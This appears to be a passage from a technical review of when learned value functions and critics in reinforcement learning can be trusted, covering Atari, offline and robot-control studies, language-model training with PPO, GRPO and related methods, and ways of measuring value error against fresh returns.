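A run can also have a steady score while its policy keeps changing. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the greedy action changes during training on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. In a version of Double DQN, one update on a batch of 32 transitions changed the greedy action in about 9% of states on average. Over 10 million updates, that is nearly a million changes in each state. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

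The agent's choice of actions keeps changing after its score has levelled off. Late in training on Pong, where the agents played almost perfectly, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states. The score can stay level if the competing actions have nearly equal values, because a small change in the estimates then reverses their order with little effect on performance. The experiments partly support this explanation. An algorithm that widens the gaps between action values made these changes substantially less frequent, but most changes were not between actions with identical effects.

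Churn resembles the chattering of linear learners, but its cause appears to be different. Schaul and colleagues took partly trained agents on five games and changed one part of the learning process at a time. Fixing the data distribution made little difference. Replacing the bootstrapped targets with complete returns also made little difference, so bootstrapping is not the main cause. Churn fell sharply only when they froze most of the network and trained a linear function on top of it. They conclude that the most likely cause is the combination of a deep network and noisy updates, since each update on a few states also changes the values of many others.

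Churn can even help agents explore. When the agents stopped taking random actions after the first 2% of training, they still learned well on many games, because the changing policy tried enough different actions. In most games, performance collapsed only when the agents also chose actions using the slowly updated target network, which removed most of the churn from their behaviour.

In other cases churn does lasting damage. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent in a task with several rooms, where the best route passes through the bottom one. The agent's performance collapsed at the 80th policy update because changes to the value network had spread to states where they were wrong. The values later appeared to recover, but only because the agent had learned to avoid the bottom room. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before updating it found the best route.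 This is one small example, but it shows that a curve can recover without the agent returning to its earlier behaviour.

Training curves can hide differences between separate runs in the same way. Suppose one run estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 9.9, and another estimates them as 9.9 and 10. The estimates differ by only 1%, but a greedy policy always picks the first action in one run and the second in the other. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies that choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a temperature. If the two runs' estimates in a state differ by at most d, and T is at least d/κ, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their policies, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most 2κ. In the example, d = 0.1,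 so T = 0.2 gives κ = 0.5. One run then chooses the first action 62% of the time and the other run chooses it 38% of the time. The divergence is 0.12, well below the limit of 1.

A learner usually has no access to the estimates of other runs, so the paper's method uses the disagreement between two critics in the same run. It raises the temperature where the critics disagree and lowers it as they converge. On 18 control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and roughly halved the variance of their returns. Learning was somewhat slower, but average performance did not fall. Much of the variation between runs is therefore avoidable. Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate, however, because both critics may share the same error.

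### Actions missing from the data

An agent that learns only from recorded data produces no return curve unless someone lets it act. The engineer sees how well the value function fits the recorded transitions, but that fit may not show how accurate the function is for actions missing from the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call errors in the estimated values of such actions extrapolation error.

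Suppose a motor force can be anything from 0 to 1, and the best force is 0.5. The data contain only forces up to 0.5, and the return rises steadily over that range. A network may extrapolate this rise and estimate the highest return for a force of 1. If a bootstrapped target uses that estimate, the error also spreads to earlier states. An agent that can act will try a force of 1 and discover the mistake, but an agent limited to fixed data cannot test the estimate.

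Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The learner was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains a policy to choose the action that its critic rates highest. They gave it three kinds of data:

- A DDPG agent's full record of a million training steps, during which it added a lot of random noise to its actions.
- The growing record of another DDPG agent, which trained on the same transitions at the same time.
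- A million transitions from an agent that had already learned the task.

The second learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three tests. The shared record gives the clearest comparison because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only the collecting agent chose the actions. The collecting agent's value estimates were very stable, while the second learner's diverged, and the second learner performed far worse in every trial. With data from the trained agent, the second learner soon preferred actions that the data did not contain and failed to learn the task.

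The proposed remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second model to propose actions similar to those in the data and chooses among these proposals and small variations of them. In every test, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data, using the same settings throughout. A tabular version provably does at least as well as that policy from any state in the data, provided that the environment is deterministic and the data also contain what follows each recorded state. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness on Atari games. When trained on data from a single policy, existing algorithms scored below both that policy and an ordinary DQN that could collect its own data. The algorithms with the highest scores also had stable value estimates.

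### More data and larger errors

In those tests, the learner could choose actions that were missing from the data. Errors can also grow when a learner only evaluates a fixed policy, even when the data include plenty of that policy's own behaviour. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested this on six standard control tasks, with five repetitions, in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021).

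They first trained an agent on each task, then evaluated its final policy using the last hidden layer of its value network as fixed features. These features should be very good, since the network had learned them for the same policy on the same task. The data always contained a million transitions from that policy, and they added transitions from a random policy. The table shows the errors of least-squares TD, which solves directly for the fixed point.

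| Random transitions added | Error on Hopper | Error on Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The true values average 321 on Hopper and 337 on Walker2d, so the error on Walker2d rises from 4% of the true value to 20%, even though all the original data remain.

Fitted methods can do much worse, because their error can grow with every round of regression, as it did on the two-state chain. Wang and colleagues prove that the total error stays bounded if the features can represent the true values and if the mean square of every linear combination of features is at most C times as large at the next states as in the data, where C is below 1/γ². For γ = 0.99 this limit is about 1.02, so the mean square can be only about 2% larger at the next states, which is as small a margin as in the stability condition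 for linear TD. This limit on the mismatch is sufficient but not necessary.

In another test, they replaced the random data with a million transitions from one of four weaker policies and checked whether fitted evaluation could distinguish the original policy from the weaker one. In 19 of the 24 combinations of task and weaker policy, the error was larger than the true difference between the two policies, and in nine it exceeded 1,000. The errors were this large even though they chose the best regularisation strength by comparing results with the true values, which an engineer with only recorded data could not do. All four comparisons succeeded on HalfCheetah, so the outcome depends heavily on the task.

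These experiments confirm that the error growth in the lower bounds for fixed data can occur in ordinary tasks, but they do not show that every method fails. Importance weighting would have worked well here, as the paper notes, because at least 30% of the data came from the policy under evaluation, though few real data sets contain that much.

### A collapse with exact targets

Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, tested whether bootstrapping explains all the failures with fixed data by removing it from a learner that balances a pole on a cart. The data were 20,000 transitions from a random policy. At each iteration, a small network learned the action values of the current policy, and the greedy policy for those values became the next one.

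They first replaced the bootstrapped targets with returns predicted by a learned model of the cart, then replaced the model with the true equations of motion. Each step made learning much more reliable, so both bootstrapping and model errors had contributed to the failures. But even with nearly exact targets, only 28 of 100 iterations produced a policy that balanced the pole for 5,000 steps from all 1,000 starting positions. For example, the policy from iteration 18 succeeded, but the one from iteration 19 failed completely.

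To find the cause, researchers saved the targets from each iteration and trained 100 new networks on them from different random starting weights. The resulting policies varied widely in quality. Neither the training error nor the held-out error predicted which policies would work.

The true values jump sharply between almost identical pole angles, because a tiny change in the angle can lead the policy into a different sequence of pushes. The network smooths over these jumps. In some states the smoothing reverses the ranking of the two actions, and a few wrong pushes in a row can topple the pole. Wissmann and colleagues conclude that learning such values is inherently an ill-posed problem, which is a broad conclusion given that their tests, though detailed, covered one task and a network of 64 hidden units. The experiment does show that a low regression error is poor evidence of a good policy,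 even when the targets are correct.

### Decline after the curve has levelled off

Many experiments stop soon after the return levels off, but some learners get worse if training continues. Researchers call a severe decline policy collapse, and Echevarrieta and colleagues note that it occurs in both value-based and policy-based methods. In *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues found that PPO first learned well on simulated robots and then lost much of its performance during long training, although the task had not changed.

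Dohare and colleagues traced part of the problem to Adam, the standard method for choosing the size of each parameter change. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the second roughly the last 1,000. If gradients stay tiny for a long time and then jump, the first average adjusts well before the second. The steps then grow to as much as 6.6 times their normal size, which can ruin a good policy. This surge disappears if both averages cover the same number of updates. They found that this change, together with a penalty on large weights, greatly reduced the collapse.

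A slower kind of decline is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained PPO to control a four-legged robot while the friction of the ground changed every 2 million steps. The agent adapted at first, but its performance later declined. Regularly resetting a small number of little-used units helped the network keep learning. Image classifiers also lose plasticity, and they have no value function, so bootstrapping cannot be the only cause.

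The two problems can look identical on an early training curve. An experiment that ends at the plateau cannot detect either of them.

### Lost positions that a Go program rates as won

The best-known failure of a strong value network involves KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs.

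The opponent's main strategy is to lead KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surround and capture it. KataGo predicts a near-certain win until the ring is almost impossible to save. Other strong Go programs share this weakness, and a human expert learned the strategy and used it to beat programs without a computer's help.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows how often newly trained opponents beat each defended program.

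| Defence | Win rate of the new opponent |
|---|---|
| training on hand-built positions of this type | 91% |
| repeated rounds of training against new opponents | 81% |
| a different network design, a vision transformer | 78% |

The defences often worked against the original attack, but none withstood an opponent trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring strategy.

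Bootstrapping plays only a small part in how KataGo learns values. Its main value target is the final result of a self-play game, which is a Monte Carlo target. Some additional outputs learn to predict the search's evaluations a few moves later, and these targets do contain current estimates. The value network also guides the search that chooses moves, so its errors influence which games it learns from. A more likely explanation than bootstrapping is that self-play produced too few positions of this kind to correct the estimates. KataGo's strength in ordinary games did not reveal the problem, because those games rarely reach such positions.

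### When the learner fails to use what it has found

Poor exploration could also explain a bad policy at the end of a smooth curve. Glen Berseth, a researcher at the Université de Montréal, compared the average return of a learned policy with that of the best 5% of the experience the agent had generated. If exploration were the only problem, the two should be close. In tests of DQN and PPO on several difficult video games, the learned policy's return stayed far below that of the agent's best experience, and longer training did not close the gap. Adding a reward for exploring widened the gap, so the agents found better behaviour faster than they learned to repeat it.

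Luck may explain part of this gap, since in a game with random events the best 5% of episodes will beat the average even if the policy is perfect. But the gap was also large in a version of Space Invaders without randomness.

The comparison does not show which part of the agent fails. DQN chooses actions directly from its value estimates, so those estimates must rank the actions wrongly somewhere along the better path. PPO has a separate policy network, which can fail to reproduce a good sequence of actions even if the critic values it correctly. *Moments Matter* (2026) proposes that a mismatch between the critic's predictions and the returns that follow causes much of the instability in methods like PPO. If so, a more accurate critic should reduce the number of updates that suddenly lower the return. Measuring that number directly takes a lot of computation, because the experimenter has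 to apply many possible updates to the same policy and run each resulting policy for several episodes.

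## How reliable are learned value functions in language-model and robot training?

Developers also use critics to train language models. An answer can run to thousands of steps and usually receives a single reward at the end, so developers have to choose how much to rely on the critic's estimates for the earlier steps.

### How a critic guides a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, each new token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. For a maths problem, a program typically checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers usually set γ to 1, so the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. The critic, often a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, estimates this probability after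 every token.

Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage is how much better the token is than the policy's average choice in that state. PPO estimates it from the TD errors δ that follow:

advantage at step t = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, this is the critic's estimate after the token minus its estimate before it. At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, which leaves the final reward minus the estimate before the token.

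Suppose a correct answer has three steps, and the critic estimates values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 before them. The TD errors are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3, so the advantage of the first step is 0.3 at λ = 0 and 0.5 at λ = 1. If the critic wrongly estimates 0.2 instead of 0.8, the advantage at λ = 0 becomes −0.3 and training discourages a good step, while the advantage at λ = 1 is still 0.5.

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) explains that at λ = 1 an inaccurate critic makes the policy's updates noisier but does not bias them. The critic's estimate is then only a baseline, which is subtracted from the reward and does not depend on the next token. Because token probabilities always sum to 1, subtracting it does not change the average update. Below λ = 1, errors in the critic's estimates for later tokens do bias the updates.

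Many developers used λ = 0.95, a common setting for simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. With this setting, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and one 1,000 tokens away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³. The estimated advantage of an early token in a long answer therefore depends almost entirely on the critic.

### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

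In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with these standard settings. Its answers soon became much shorter, and it scored only 5.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

They traced the collapse to two problems. The first was that the critic was initialised from a reward model trained to score complete answers. The reward model gave lower scores to less complete answers, so the critic's estimates rose along an answer even when the chance of success had not changed. Each rise produced a positive TD error. Early tokens had more of these errors ahead of them, so they received the largest advantages, which pushed the policy towards short answers.

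The second problem was that the critic's training targets also used λ = 0.95. Almost none of the final reward reached the targets for early tokens, so the critic learned the values of those tokens mainly from its own estimates. As in the corridor, information about the reward had to move backwards in stages.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on complete returns while the policy stayed fixed. They then used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a separate λ for the policy. With both changes, accuracy rose to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for a method without a critic. The policy's own λ also mattered:

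| λ for the policy, with λ = 1 for the critic | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

Some bootstrapping therefore helped the policy, presumably because the reduction in noise outweighed the added bias. Yuan and colleagues argue that using a separate λ for the critic adds no bias to the policy's updates, but their derivation shows this only for the baseline. When the policy's λ is below 1, the advantage still includes the critic's estimates for later states and their errors.

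Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

For 10,000 tokens this gives λ = 0.998. The final reward then has a weight of 0.37 for a token 500 places from the end, but still only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the first token. VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for plain PPO and 50 for DAPO, the best earlier method without a critic. The score fell to 11 without the critic's initial training, to 33 without the separate λ, and to 45 without the length rule. Three repeated runs peaked at 60 or 61.

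These results show that a well-trained critic can support heavy bootstrapping over long answers. But we can't attribute the ten-point lead over DAPO to the critic alone, because VAPO included four other changes, such as extra training on correct answers, and removing any one of them lowered the score by 5 to 14 points.

### Checking a critic against fresh rollouts

A critic can be inaccurate even without bootstrapping. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested critics trained on complete returns, with λ = 1 for the policy as well. A language model can restart from any partial answer, so the paper estimated a partial answer's true value by having the model finish it 256 times, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.03.

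Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, on competition maths problems, the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model often gave high values to partial answers that were almost certain to fail, and low values to good ones. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the measured value started low and rose to about 65% during training. Given five possible next steps from the same partial answer, the critic picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training.

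The same critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, meaning that their estimates accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in returns. Engineers usually take this as a sign of a good fit, but a critic can reach it without being able to rank two possible next steps. Suppose the model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that distinguishes only these two kinds of problem, and ignores the answer so far, would have an explained variance of 0.81.

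VinePPO replaces the critic with the average result of nine new continuations from each step. It matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and in two thirds of the time on a larger one. The answers in these tests had at most 1,024 tokens. On a task that takes an agent an hour, nine extra attempts from every step would take far more computation.

Larger critics may not solve the problem. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, with ten runs at each size. The average error was similar at every size, but errors varied sharply between runs of the same size. They suggest that some value functions require a long chain of calculations, which a network cannot perform when it outputs a number in one pass.

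The alternative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It had a lower error at every size, and its error fell as the critic grew. The table shows how often each type of critic picked the best of several possible continuations.

| Continuations to choose from | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
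| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The better critic improved the policy only modestly. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for an ordinary critic and 50.2% for a method without a critic, and each training iteration used about 2.1 times the computing resources of standard PPO. Shan and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as a critic without further training. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their much smaller trained critic. A value is the chance that a particular policy will succeed, and GPT-5 had little information about that policy, though it may be better at interpreting the problem itself.

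### Group averages instead of critics

Many developers responded to these problems by dropping the critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) dates the shift in open-source work to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods like GRPO as the default and notes that a full-sized critic doubles memory requirements.

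GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's own reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so every token in a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and every token in a wrong answer has −0.25. The method does not bootstrap. Including an answer's own reward in the average only multiplies the advantages by a constant, here 7/8. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the weight each prompt receives.

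Group averages have several drawbacks. A correct early step in a wrong answer receives the same penalty as the mistake that made the answer wrong. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them. The learner also has to wait for the slowest answer in each group, and by then the policy may have changed.

These drawbacks grow when the model acts as an agent, for example by running commands and reading the results over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts such tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to a million tokens. It estimates that with 100 turns and one pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for returning to PPO. Coding tools often split one session into several samples when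 they summarise earlier text or start sub-agents, so it is unclear which samples belong in the same group.

### What extra information can a critic use?

A critic can also use information that the policy does not have, such as a reference solution. Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with λ = 1. On a multi-turn Sudoku task, giving the critic the solved grid produced the largest improvement in their experiments. On a program-reasoning task, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, but a critic that also received the other answers in the group and their rewards did better than both.

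Updates are guaranteed to be unbiased only if the information given to the critic does not depend on the token being evaluated. A critic that sees an answer's final reward while evaluating that answer can predict the reward exactly. If it does, then at λ = 1 every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. The KAT-Coder report lists final rewards and test outcomes among the critic's inputs, so the guarantee does not cover that design if those results come from the attempt being scored.

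### The 2026 evidence on long tasks

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) argued for using critics in agent training. Their method, SAO, uses one attempt per prompt and updates the policy as soon as an attempt finishes. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, SAO raised a model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%. GRPO with the same clipping rule reached 27.0%, solving 14 fewer tasks than SAO. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its agent training.

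To keep SAO's critic reliable, Hou and colleagues had to train it on more data before reinforcement learning began, update it twice for every policy update, and freeze its attention layers, where they had found the instability. Plain VAPO and plain GRPO both collapsed in the same setting, although VAPO had been stable in earlier runs. A method's stability in one training system is therefore weak evidence that it will be stable in another, whether or not it uses a critic.

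Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control, maths and agents that work in a computer terminal. They explain the results with two quantities. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true policy gradient, and is 1 when the directions match. The noise scale ν measures how much individual updates vary around that average. With B attempts per update, the expected alignment of the actual update is roughly

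c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose a bootstrapped critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a group average has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts per update, the expected alignment is 0.57 for the critic's update and 0.30 for the group average's. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.80 for the critic and 0.95 for the group average. The group average does better with more attempts because the extra data reduces noise but doesn't correct the critic's bias.

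The experiments broadly followed this pattern. The table shows which method performed best at the largest batch size Wei and colleagues tested. The column headings give the weight of the final reward at the first step of a long attempt.

| Task | Heavy bootstrapping (weight about 0.00005) | Light bootstrapping (weight about 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO | GRPO |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO | tie |
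| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO | critic |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | tie | critic |
| Maths | GRPO | tie |
| Terminal agents | not tested | tie |

For terminal agents, the critic led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update. With 2,048 attempts, all methods were within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO used 18–29% less computation. These agent results come from one training run per setting, and the critics had access to the hidden tests that graded each task. In the control tasks, a critic used only as a baseline (λ = 1) scored within 0.004 of the lightly bootstrapped version on a 0-to-1 scale, so most of the critic's benefit in those tasks came from noise reduction that requires no bootstrapping.

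Other results are mixed. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) matched or beat group averages with one answer per prompt, but only on maths and on tasks scored with a written rubric. *LightningRL* (2026) reports that adding a critic lowered accuracy on grade-school maths from 90.3% to 80.7%. Its model changes many tokens in a single step, which may make values unusually hard to learn, so the result may not apply to ordinary language models or agents.

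### Training on the critic's estimates alone

Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, went furthest with bootstrapping. Their method, AC2, uses λ = 0 on many problems, so most updates there involve no final reward:

1. AC2 takes an earlier attempt at a mathematical proof and cuts it at a random point.
2. The policy writes 16 continuations from that point.
3. If the critic has recently been accurate on this problem, each continuation stops after 10,000 tokens and the critic scores it. Otherwise, the policy finishes all 16 and receives real rewards.
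4. Each continuation's advantage is its score minus the average of the 16.
5. The critic learns to predict that average for the starting point, so on the first kind of problem it learns largely from its own estimates.

As a check, the policy still finishes its attempts on a quarter of the problems where the critic has qualified. AC2 passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% using 2.5 times less computation to generate text, and later reached 20.6%.

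Checking the critic's accuracy on each problem was essential. In a variant that used the critic on every problem once its average error was low, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over ten training steps, while the matching run with the check reached 15.3%. With shorter continuations of 2,000 tokens, the score also peaked early and then declined. A low average error thus did not show that the critic was reliable on each problem, just as a linear learner can have a low average error and still estimate the value of a rare state badly.

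AC2 requires the same problems to recur during training, because it needs completed attempts to check the critic. Wen and colleagues identify this as its main limitation. A robot or software agent that rarely faces the same task twice could not use the method in this form.

### Does Q-learning scale to long horizons?

Robot learners often use Q-learning or related methods because these can reuse recorded data. Seohong Park, a reinforcement-learning researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that Q-learning does not yet scale to tasks with long horizons. Each bootstrapped target contains some error, and the errors build up over the many steps between an action and its reward. Supervised learning does not have this problem, because its targets do not depend on the model's own predictions.

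Suppose every target adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction and the discount factor γ is 0.999. The accumulated error is then 0.01/(1 − 0.999) = 10. If each target instead uses 50 recorded rewards before it bootstraps, the accumulated error is 0.01/(1 − 0.999⁵⁰), or about 0.2.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested this idea on difficult offline tasks, with data sets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many existing algorithms levelled off well below the best possible performance despite the extra data. Several ways of shortening the horizon improved results substantially, and SHARSA, a simple method that does this, scaled best. Because shortening the horizon helped after adding data had not, this is good evidence that the horizon was a major obstacle in those tasks.

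Shorter horizons also have drawbacks. Fifty recorded rewards reflect the decisions of whoever collected the data, which may be worse than those of the policy being trained. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning only from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data and no randomness. For example, if two routes differ only in a reward at step 50, a learner that scores separate ten-step segments, with no value estimate at the end of each, will score both routes equally at the start.

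Oleh Rybkin and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2025. On standard simulated-control benchmarks, they found that the data and computation needed to reach a given score traded off predictably, depending on the number of updates per new observation, so they could use small experiments to choose settings for larger ones. The two findings are compatible. Rybkin's agents collected their own data, which lets an agent discover its overestimates, and existing methods could already learn the benchmark tasks. The result does not show that the same trend continues on tasks with much longer horizons.

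### Which theorems apply?

The convergence theorem for value tables allows γ = 1 if every episode ends, and an answer with a length limit always ends. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 1,000 tokens, so a value table would be useless. The table below gives the closest result for each practice.

| Practice | Closest theorem | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Critic trained on complete returns for a fixed policy | regression finds the best linear fit | the accuracy of a neural network |
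| Critic as a baseline, λ = 1 | policy updates are unbiased for any critic | noise, and the quality of the final policy |
| Group averages, without division by the standard deviation | policy updates are unbiased up to a constant factor | which steps deserve the credit |
| Critic with λ below 1 | on-policy linear TD(λ) converges for a fixed policy | neural networks and changing policies |
| AC2, with λ = 0 on qualified problems | none for the full method | whether the accuracy check prevents instability |
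| Offline Q-learning on large data sets | error bounds that assume completeness and coverage | whether real networks and data meet those assumptions |

The guarantee of unbiased updates is the most useful of these in practice, because it holds however poor the critic is. It applies only to a single update computed from fresh samples of the current policy. PPO usually makes several updates from the same samples and clips some of those updates, and asynchronous systems such as SAO train on samples from older policies. Their updates can therefore be biased even at λ = 1.

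## Which measurements show whether a learned value function can be trusted?

Engineers most often watch the training loss. For a bootstrapped learner, this is usually the mean squared difference between the estimates and their targets. Because the targets contain other estimates, a low loss shows mainly that the estimates are consistent with one another, and consistent estimates can all be badly wrong.

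### How a small Bellman error can hide a large value error

In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto and colleagues explain the problem with an identity. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so for any estimated function

Bellman error = value error − γ × (average value error at the next step)

Successive value errors of the same sign and similar size mostly cancel in the Bellman error. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every estimate is 100 too high. The Bellman error is then 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. Now suppose each estimate is 1 too high or 1 too low at random. The Bellman error has size 0.01 where two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 where they differ, so its average size is again 1. The two functions have the same average Bellman error, but the first function's value errors are 100 times larger. With γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 along the policy's path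 allows an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Missing data can completely break the link between Bellman error and value error, as happened when the corridor robot never reached the dock. In a simple example with two states and no rewards, both true values are 0, and the data contain only the transition from the first state to the second. Estimates of C and C/γ then give zero Bellman error on the data, but the first state's value is wrong by C, for any C. If the estimates are instead 0 and −C/γ, the first state has the correct value but a Bellman error of C.

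Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on five simulated robots. The simulator had no randomness, so they could compute the Bellman error exactly. They learned the values of a fully trained policy by fitted evaluation, Monte Carlo learning, and direct minimisation, which changes both the estimate and its target to reduce the Bellman error.

With a million transitions from the policy itself, direct minimisation reached the lowest Bellman error but typically had the highest value error. A smaller test used a single run of 1,000 steps on HalfCheetah, with no relevant transitions missing:

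| Method | Average Bellman error | Average value error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | 0.41 | 23.4 |
| Fitted evaluation | 0.76 | 8.9 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The order does not always reverse. On a simulated humanoid, Monte Carlo had the lowest error of both kinds.

The Bellman error was even less informative when a noisier policy collected the data. At the highest noise level on HalfCheetah, direct minimisation reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.09, yet its estimates were off by 50% of the average true value. Fitted evaluation had a Bellman error of 144, but its estimates were off by only 25%.

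The Bellman error was useful only for comparing functions trained by minimising it directly, and only on the policy's own data, where its correlation with the value error was between 0.74 and 0.99. On data from a slightly noisier policy, the correlation was negative for all five robots, so functions with lower Bellman errors tended to be less accurate.

Random transitions can also give a wrong value function a lower TD error than the true one. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, note that the mean squared TD error equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target, which depends on the value function. Suppose a start state leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward −1, after which the episode ends, and γ = 1. The true values of the three states are 0, 1 and −1,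 and their mean squared TD error is 0.5, all of it from the random first step. The wrong values 0, 0.5 and −0.5 have an error of only 0.25. Testing on held-out transitions doesn't help, because the wrong values would have the lower error there too.

### Comparing estimates with fresh returns

The most direct test is to start the agent in a chosen state, run its policy many times, and compare the average return with the estimate. If the returns have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 rollouts estimates the true value with a standard error of 1. Each rollout also has to be long enough. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a rollout has to run for 459 steps before the remaining rewards can add at most 1 to the return, and with γ = 0.999 it has to run for about 6,900.

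An engineer often cannot put a physical robot back into exactly the same state, so each visit gives only one noisy return. Such returns can still rank value functions, because the mean squared difference between the returns and the estimates equals the mean squared value error plus the variance of the returns, which is the same for every value function. In the example with payments of 1 and −1, this mean squared difference is 0.5 for the true values and 0.625 for the wrong ones, so the true values rank first.

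Estimated values should be compared with actual returns state by state, or at least group by group for similar states. If half the estimates are 10 too high and the other half 10 too low, the average estimate still equals the average return.

Rollouts measure the value of the policy the agent follows, whereas Q-learning tries to estimate the values of the best policy. If an estimate is higher than the greedy policy's return, the estimate may be too high even for the best policy, or the greedy policy may be worse than the best one. Rollouts alone don't distinguish these cases, but in both the agent receives less reward than estimated.

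The choice of starting states matters as much as the number of rollouts. The corridor robot that someone always lifted out at cell 3 ended with no TD error, but if an engineer starts it in cell 3 and leaves it alone, it earns 1, although its estimate was 5. Engineers can therefore reserve some starting states for testing only. This shows whether the estimates are accurate outside the training states, but only for the kinds of state the engineers thought to reserve. Random sampling can miss rare states too. If the estimate fails in one starting state in 1,000, a test of 1,000 random starts has a 37% chance of including no such state.

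### When nobody can run the policy

In medicine and some other fields, trying out a new policy may be too dangerous. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the policy's return from data that another policy collected. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the popular methods into two groups. Importance sampling reweights the recorded rewards and is unbiased, but its variance grows exponentially with the length of the task. Methods such as fitted evaluation and learned models of the environment avoid this exponential growth, but they have settings such as the network design and the learning rate, so the engineer also needs a way to check the evaluation itself.

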